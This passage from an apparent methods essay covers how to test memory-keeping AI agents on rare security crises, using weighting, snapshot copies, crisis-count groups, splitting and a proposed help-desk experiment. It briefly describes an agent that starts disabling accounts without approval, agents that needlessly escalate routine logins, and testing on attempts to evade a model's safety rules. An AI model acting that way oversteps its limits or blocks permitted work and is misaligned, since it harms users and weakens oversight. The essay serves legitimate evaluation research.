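Newer models may handle such histories better. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason before answering, stayed close to choosing the option with the higher expected payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 strayed much further from that choice when they read the lists than when they read the probabilities directly. Each model chose only once after reading the lists, so the study did not test whether a model's caution would rise or fall over later rounds.

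The models in Nakayashiki's tests, most of them even newer, also showed little sign of chasing the last result. Without a lesson in memory, they rarely abandoned the better tool after a chance failure, and they chose the worse one only 0.3% of the time after it had succeeded by luck. But they could consult a log of each tool's reliability, whereas the models in the repeated games had to work out the odds from the payoffs. A written lesson did sway some of them, so a recent crisis may affect current agents more through a note written about it than through its place in the history. Repeating the older experiment round by round with current models would test this, but no one seems to have done so yet.

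### When one crisis causes another

Real crises often cluster. For example, an outage may lock staff out of their accounts, and an attacker may then pose as the help desk. If testers inject crises independently of one another, the agent will experience the wrong pattern of crises even if the average rate is correct.

Suppose the chance of a crisis is about 0.05% after an ordinary task but 50% after another crisis. The overall natural rate is still one in 1,000, but crises come in clusters of two on average. If testers inject crises independently at that same rate, every event weight equals one, so reweighting changes nothing. Yet the two histories differ greatly:

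| Over 1,000 tasks | Natural, clustered crises | Injected, independent crises |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of crises | 1 | 1 |
| Agents that meet no crisis | 61% | 37% |
| Chance that the task after a crisis is also a crisis | 50% | 0.1% |
| Agents whose memory trace reaches 3 units | About 6% | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

In this example, the trial would underestimate how often agents write the standing rule. Clustering can therefore make a trial look too reassuring, even though oversampling usually exposes an agent to too many crises.

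Whole-run weights can correct for this, but only if they use the joint probability of the sequence:

P(X_1, …, X_T) = P(X_1) × P(X_2 | X_1) × … × P(X_T | X_1, …, X_{T−1})

In a run's joint probability, each factor is the natural probability of an event given everything before it. Because this trial does not oversample crises, multiplying the separate event weights would give every run a weight of one. With the joint probability, a run with two crises in a row gets a weight of about 206, while a run with two separate crises gets about 0.1. Even without oversampling, exp(L), which measures how many runs the testers need, is about 18, compared with 11 for independent crises at five times their natural rate.

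The testers also have to know how crises cluster. To estimate the 50% chance with a standard error of 10 percentage points, they would need to observe what followed 25 crises, which would take about 25,000 natural tasks. Real clusters are harder to describe, because an outage may cause its next crisis a week later.

Injecting crises independently can also teach the agent that crises come alone. After containing one breach, it may return to routine work without checking for a second. Natural clusters can cause the opposite error if the agent treats five notes about one outage as five unrelated problems.

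*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) tested how often repeated but related observations lead to false memories. In synthetic tests, 59.7% of the memories were false when a system stored claims because they recurred. Grouping observations that shared a source and checking for counterevidence reduced this to 4.0%. On 120 candidate memories from real records, a similar approach stored few false ones but sent 69% of the candidates to a person for review. A simpler rule, which sent every claim with related sources for review, stored nearly as few false memories and required a person to check only 49% of the candidates.

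## Trial designs that keep the agent's experience natural

Testers can study how an agent handles crises without filling its history with them. They can stage crises for copies of an agent that has so far met crises at the natural rate, or they can include only as many crises in each run as the agent could plausibly meet in deployment. These designs need more ordinary tasks than an oversampled trial, and each leaves some questions unanswered.

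### Staging crises on copies

Suppose an agent works through 1,000 tasks with crises at the natural rate of 0.001. Testers periodically save a snapshot of the agent, start a copy from it, and give the copy a staged breach. They record how the copy responds and then delete it, while the original continues without experiencing the breach. Staging 50 crises this way takes 1,050 tasks, 5% more than the oversampled trial.

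The testers can then combine two results:

Natural failure rate = (1 − p) × (originals' failure rate on ordinary tasks) + p × (copies' failure rate in crises)

Both come from agents with natural histories, so the surplus crises cannot bias either of them.

The copies should come from many runs, because 50 copies of one agent share the same notes and may share the same quirks. When Ye and colleagues repeated identical runs three times on 180 web tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The copies should also match the natural timing of crises. If half of all crises directly follow another crisis, half of the copies should come from agents that have just been through one.

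A snapshot has to include everything that could affect what happens next. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) branches conversations between agents and simulated users. Its snapshots include the agent's memory and intermediate reasoning, the simulated user's state, and the environment, including the side effects of earlier tool calls. If the agent's model trains during use, the snapshot must also include its parameters.

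Some tools for restoring agents leave the agent's context unchanged. *Planarian* (2026), for example, can return an agent's files and remote services to an earlier point, but the agent still remembers its failed attempts. Those memories help it recover from a mistake, but after a crisis trial it would remember the crisis. Each copy also needs its own environment, because the original would learn about the crisis if a copy recorded it in a notebook they share.

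If testers delete the copy straight after the crisis, they see only its immediate reaction. To measure the after-effects, they can start two copies from the same snapshot, give one a crisis and the other an ordinary task, and then give both the same later tasks. *WhatIf* (2026) branches large simulations of agents in a similar way, restoring each agent's prompt history before continuing.

A single pair of copies proves little, because two copies could come to behave differently by chance even without a crisis. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a fork does not by itself establish causation, and that researchers still need repeats and explicit assumptions about randomisation. In the running example, one crisis adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate of needless escalation. Estimating that effect with a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 8,000 ordinary tasks after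 the crisis, such as 200 in each of 40 copies, and another 8,000 in the comparison copies.

This design also requires testers to wait while an agent works through all 50,000 tasks if they want to study one with that much natural experience. Few originals will have met several crises, so testers will learn little about agents that have.

### Grouping runs by number of crises

Testers can fill that gap by deciding in advance how many crises each run will contain. They run some agents with no crises, some with exactly one, some with two, and so on, and then weight each group by how often deployment would produce that number:

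Natural average = Σ_k P(k crises) × (average over runs with exactly k crises)

If each of 1,000 tasks has a 0.001 probability of being a crisis, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 crises in a run are about 0.37, 0.37, 0.18 and 0.06. Four groups of runs, one for each count, therefore cover about 98% of natural histories. Testers choose how many runs to put in each group instead of leaving it to chance, which avoids the very high variance of whole-run weights.

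Researchers who simulate quantum computers use the same method, because faults in their circuits are also rare. *Computing logical error thresholds with the Pauli Frame Sparse Representation* (2026) simulates groups of circuits with exactly k faults each, then weights each group's failure rate by the binomial probability of k faults.

The crises within each run must fall where the natural process would put them. If crises occur independently, testers can pick k of the 1,000 positions at random. In the running example, an agent that meets one crisis at a random point needlessly escalates 0.1% of ordinary tasks on average. If testers always put the crisis first, the average would be 0.2%. If crises cluster, both the group probabilities and the positions must reflect that.

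The omitted histories can affect the estimate more than their 2% share suggests. *Improved performance of the Bacon-Shor code with Steane's syndrome extraction method* (2024) bounds the error by assuming first that the missing groups never fail, then that they always do. In the running example, sampling only the groups with up to three crises would put the rate of needless escalation between 0.09% and 2.0%. Adding the groups with four and five crises would narrow this to between 0.10% and 0.16%, but each new group needs enough runs. *Dynamical subset sampling of quantum error correcting protocols* (2023) notes that adding a group reduces the error from leaving it out but can raise the overall sampling uncertainty, because the first estimate for that group rests on few samples.

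*Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) shows that the most efficient way to divide the runs is in proportion to each group's probability multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Suppose the testers only want to count failed crises, and the agent fails 10% of them. Runs without crises can't contain failures, so about half of the runs should have one crisis, a third should have two, and the rest more. This would require a little over half as many runs as sampling at the natural rate. The reduction is modest because each run still contains fewer than two crises on average. Testers can get more data from each run by staging further crises on copies.

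Grouping also helps when testers don't know the natural rate. If operators have seen one crisis in 1,000 tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. With snapshots, the testers have to choose a rate before the originals start work. With groups, they can change their minds afterwards. *Fault Tolerance with Bare Ancillae* (2017) notes that the failure rate within a group does not depend on the underlying fault rate, so researchers can calculate it once and reuse it. The same holds for agents if crises are independent and the kinds of crisis stay the same:

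| Crises in run | Needless escalation | Share of runs at p = 0.0005 | Share at p = 0.001 | Share at p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 4 or more | 0.4% or more | 0.2% | 2% | 14% |

At the highest of these rates, the testers would need groups of up to five crises to cover 98% of histories. Over 50,000 tasks at p = 0.001, most agents would meet between 40 and 60 crises. Grouping would then save very little effort, because natural histories would already contain plenty of crises and most of the effort would go into running the ordinary tasks between them.

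### Splitting runs that approach a crisis

Some crises build up in stages. Suppose that in a simulated company, an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing a password, then a 10% chance of getting past the login checks, and then a 10% chance of reaching sensitive files. The chance of a full breach is 0.001. If testers start 100 runs, the attacker will steal a password in about ten of them. The testers save those ten and start ten copies of each. The attacker gets past the login checks in about ten of these 100 copies, and the testers start ten copies of each of those. About ten of the new copies end in a breach. This takes about 300 partial runs, instead of the roughly 10,000 runs the testers would otherwise need to see ten breaches.

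This method is called splitting. Each breach counts for 1/100, because two rounds of copying multiplied its chance of appearing by 100. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020), which applies the method to power generation, points out that unlike importance sampling, it doesn't change the underlying probabilities. Every copy of a learning agent therefore has a history that could have occurred in deployment, including the warnings before the breach. If the testers let the copies continue with their weights, they can estimate the after-effects too. But the ten breaches are less informative than ten independent ones, because several may descend from the same original run.

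At each stage, testers have to save the whole situation, including everything the agent has learned. Whenever a simulated communication network reaches the next level, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) stores all the simulator state needed for a restart.

Testers also need a score that shows how close each run is to a crisis. In the example, they can count the stages the attacker has completed. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes finding a good score as a well-known and difficult problem. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from examples by measuring how close a model's internal representation of an input is to those of known failures. In tests on attempts to get around a language model's safety rules, its estimates came within 2.6% of the reference probabilities on average, though the references were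 uncertain by about 28%. The method needs labelled failures, and the tests did not involve agents that learn.

Even a good score may come too late for splitting to help. Finkel and O'Gorman (2024), in *Bringing statistics to storylines*, explain why splitting works for hot summers but not for sudden rainstorms. If researchers copy a weather simulation when heavy rain starts, the storm ends before the copies diverge, so all the copies produce nearly the same storm. Copying the simulation earlier gives more variety, but researchers then have to reject the copies that never produce a storm. In a simple model of the atmosphere, copying earlier was still about ten times as efficient as ordinary simulation. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) later used this method successfully for short spells of heat and rain in an idealised climate model.

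Early copying requires some sign that a crisis may be coming. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI model's forecasts, which can anticipate extremes weeks ahead. Testers could try to forecast which simulated companies are heading for a breach. But if they draw a dangerous instruction at random from a list, forecasts can't help, because every run is equally likely to have a crisis until the instruction arrives. In that case, staging crises on snapshots is better.

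### Comparing doses and schedules

To learn how the number of crises changes an agent, testers can also run separate agents at several injected rates, with the crises spread out in some runs and bunched together in others. They can then give copies of all the agents the same test tasks. The schedule matters because a burst of crises may lead an agent to write a standing rule, as in the memory-trace example, when the same number of spaced crises would not.

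A further group of agents should meet harmless events as often as the oversampled group meets surplus crises. For example, testers could replace each surplus crisis with a notice of planned maintenance that is as long as a breach report and interrupts the agent in the same way. If these agents also start escalating routine logins, the frequent interruptions are probably responsible. If only the agents with surplus crises do so, the content of the crises matters.

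It is tempting to test only high doses, where the effects should be easiest to see, and extrapolate down to the natural rate. This fails if the effect reverses. In the earlier model of habituation and sensitization, agents that have met 20, 30 and 50 crises escalate the next one 52%, 43% and 35% of the time. The curve

R = 30 + 60e^(−m/20)

fits these three results almost perfectly, where m is the number of crises already met. It predicts that an agent with one past crisis will escalate the next 87% of the time. A straight line through the results for 20 and 50 crises predicts 63%. The true figure in the model is 66%, up from 60% before the first crisis, whereas both extrapolations imply that the first crisis makes the agent less responsive.

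Finding no effect at a particular dose isn't reassuring either, since the two processes in this model cancel out after 14 crises. Testers therefore need results at doses of zero, one, two and three crises, the same groups they need for a natural estimate. Higher doses are still useful for finding what might go wrong.

Comparing four rates and three schedules, with 20 runs of 1,000 tasks for each combination, would take 240,000 tasks. Fewer runs may not be enough, because success rates in identical runs had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points in some of the domains that Ye and colleagues tested. With that much variation, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of 3.3 points with three runs per group and 1.3 points with 20. Agents whose model weights change need repeated runs for the same reason. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems that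 developers keep updating, compares each update with the starting version and repeats the training with a different random seed. This separates the effect of order from the ordinary variation between training runs.

### Telling the agent or restoring its memory

An easier option is to keep the oversampled trial and tell the agent the real crisis rate. The agent would still have an unusual history, and Laubrock's results suggest that it might adjust too little or far too much, so disclosure is more useful as an additional comparison. If agents with surplus crises escalate too often, but those also told the real rate behave like agents from a natural trial, the surplus crises probably changed the agents' beliefs about how common crises are. If telling them makes no difference, testers should check whether a habit or a misleading note is the cause.

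Testers could instead restore the agent's memory to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves the whole long-term memory every time it changes, so that an agent can return to an earlier point as if the later information had never arrived. Testers then don't have to find every rule that the agent derived from a crisis. But at q = 0.05, the first crisis comes after about 20 tasks on average, so restoring the memory from before that crisis would also remove nearly all of the agent's ordinary experience.

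Restoring the notes also wouldn't undo any training on the crises. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes three interventions on stored notes, which are to stop the agent from writing them, stop it from reading them, or clear them all. These can help testers find what caused a change in the agent's behavior. If an agent stops raising needless alarms when it can't read its notes, it was probably relying on them. If the alarms continue, the cause may be in its context or its model weights.

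As an easier substitute for snapshots, testers can also prevent the agent from writing notes during staged crises. This only works if they clear the agent's context and reverse any changes to its files afterwards, and they can't use it to measure the after-effects.

### Crises that the agent causes

Crises can come from outside, but an agent can also cause one, for instance by leaving a password in a shared file. The natural rate of crises then depends on how the agent behaves, which may depend on the crises it has already faced.

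Suppose an agent starts with a crisis rate of 0.001 but becomes more careful after its first breach, halving the rate. About 15% of such agents would meet two or more crises in 1,000 tasks, compared with 26% if the rate stayed the same. A tester using ordinary binomial probabilities would therefore give too much weight to runs with several crises. Injecting crises on a fixed schedule would also hide the benefit of the agent's new caution, because crises would keep coming however careful it was. If the agent became less careful instead, the tester would give runs with several crises too little weight.

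The solution is to simulate the conditions that lead to crises and let the agent's actions determine whether a crisis happens. For example, testers might simulate an attacker who searches shared files for passwords. Splitting suits this kind of trial because it needs early signs of a crisis, and the agent's mistakes provide them. The results depend on how realistic the simulated attacker is.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. The environment can react to what the agent does, as the attacker would, or the agent can choose its own next input, for example by deciding which tool to use. The paper recommends that test environments support both, along with task sequences that testers write in advance.

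### Frameworks for testing agents over time

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a learning system's behaviour develops, instead of relying on a test at release. They propose long simulated deployments in which testers regularly pause the system's learning and measure its abilities and tendencies. The results would show what kinds of behaviour the system can develop, and could be used to train monitors that predict how a deployed system's behaviour will change. The paper reports no experiments.

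The paper also gives two reasons why such tests could miss some patterns of behaviour. Small differences in experience may grow until two similar agents behave very differently. Agents may also settle into several distinct patterns, and trial runs might reveal only some of them. Although a single run can show that a dangerous pattern exists, more runs can never prove that there are no others.

Oversampling therefore has a legitimate use in finding rare problems. If one natural history in 1,000 leads an agent to start disabling accounts without approval, 100 natural runs have less than a 10% chance of including such a history. A crisis-heavy trial might find the problem much sooner. The testers could then report that the behavior is possible and use one of the other designs to estimate how often it would occur.

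Another framework, AgingBench, has already produced results. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran more than 400 simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions, with ten memory systems and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At fixed checkpoints, the agents answer questions from their memory without changing it, much as in the read-only tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, score the answers.

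Zhu and colleagues measure the effect of a single event by comparing a run that contains it with an otherwise matching run that does not. In their study, the event was replacing the model that maintains the memory, halfway through the history or a little later. In the worst case, an agent lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than in the comparison run. Most systems that search stored records were barely affected. Testers could use the same paired design with a crisis as the event.

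The results also depended heavily on the agent. When the model managed its own notes, GPT-4o mini had lost 76% of the planted facts by session 50, while GPT-6 Luna had lost 9%. Agents also did worse when a task depended on a remembered fact than when they were asked for it directly. A crisis trial should therefore give the agent a routine login to handle instead of asking it when it would raise an alarm. AgingBench contains no crises, so it provides methods for such a trial but no evidence about the effects of surplus crises.

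Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, add a comparison with a frozen agent. They give the same tasks to an agent that keeps its experience and to one that starts each task afresh, and subtract one score from the other:

Gain on task t = (score with experience) − (score without experience)

The results are averages over five runs, which may present the tasks in different orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when it kept its full history in context, capturing about 25% of the possible improvement and beating the dedicated memory systems. A high gain does not rule out harm from crises, because an agent could get better at searching a database while becoming too quick to raise alarms. Testers would need to score search skill and readiness to raise alarms separately.

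Repeated measurements can show when a change appears and how long it lasts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends testing the same ability before an experience, immediately afterwards and after a delay, and logging what happened in between. In a crisis trial, the log should record every alarm, new note and change to the agent's instructions.

### An experiment on one model

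The central claim is that event weights correct the results of a frozen agent but not those of a learning agent. Testers could check this with one model whose parameters stay fixed, running a simulated IT help desk. The learning version keeps notes between tasks, while the frozen version loses its notes and context after each one. There would be five groups:

| Group | Keeps notes | Crises per task | Harmless interruptions per task |
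|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, natural | Yes | 0.1% | None |
| Learning, crisis-heavy | Yes | 5% | None |
| Learning, interrupted | Yes | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Frozen, natural | No | 0.1% | None |
| Frozen, crisis-heavy | No | 5% | None |

Each group would have 30 runs of 1,000 tasks. Matching runs would use the same list of ordinary tasks in the same order, with crises or interruptions replacing some of them. The list should include many harmless but unfamiliar logins, so that the agent can raise needless alarms. The main result would be the share of ordinary tasks that the agent needlessly escalates, after applying event weights.

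If identical runs vary by about 4 percentage points, as they sometimes did for Ye and colleagues, 30 runs per group would reliably detect a difference of about 3 points, which is smaller than the 4.9-point bias in the running example. The experiment would take 150,000 tasks and cost $15,000 at ten cents per task.

After each learning run, the testers would also give separate copies of the agent 20 staged crises and 100 ordinary tasks. This adds 10,800 tasks in total and would show whether the surplus crises changed how the agent responds to the next crisis. The testers could ask a few more copies how likely they think it is that they are being tested, since suspicion might explain some of the differences.

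The weighted results of the two frozen groups should agree. If they don't, something is wrong with the weights or the tasks, and the testers should fix it before drawing any conclusion about learning. If the frozen groups agree but the natural and crisis-heavy learning groups differ by more than chance would explain, the central claim holds for this agent. If the interrupted group shows the same change as the crisis-heavy group, the event weights have still failed, but frequent interruptions are a more likely cause than the crises themselves.

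The claim would fail for this agent and this measure if the learning groups also agreed to within a margin the testers had set in advance, such as 3 points, though smaller biases could still exist. At q = 0.005, the rule in the running example produces a bias of only 0.4 points, and detecting it would take more than 1,500 runs per group if runs varied just as much.
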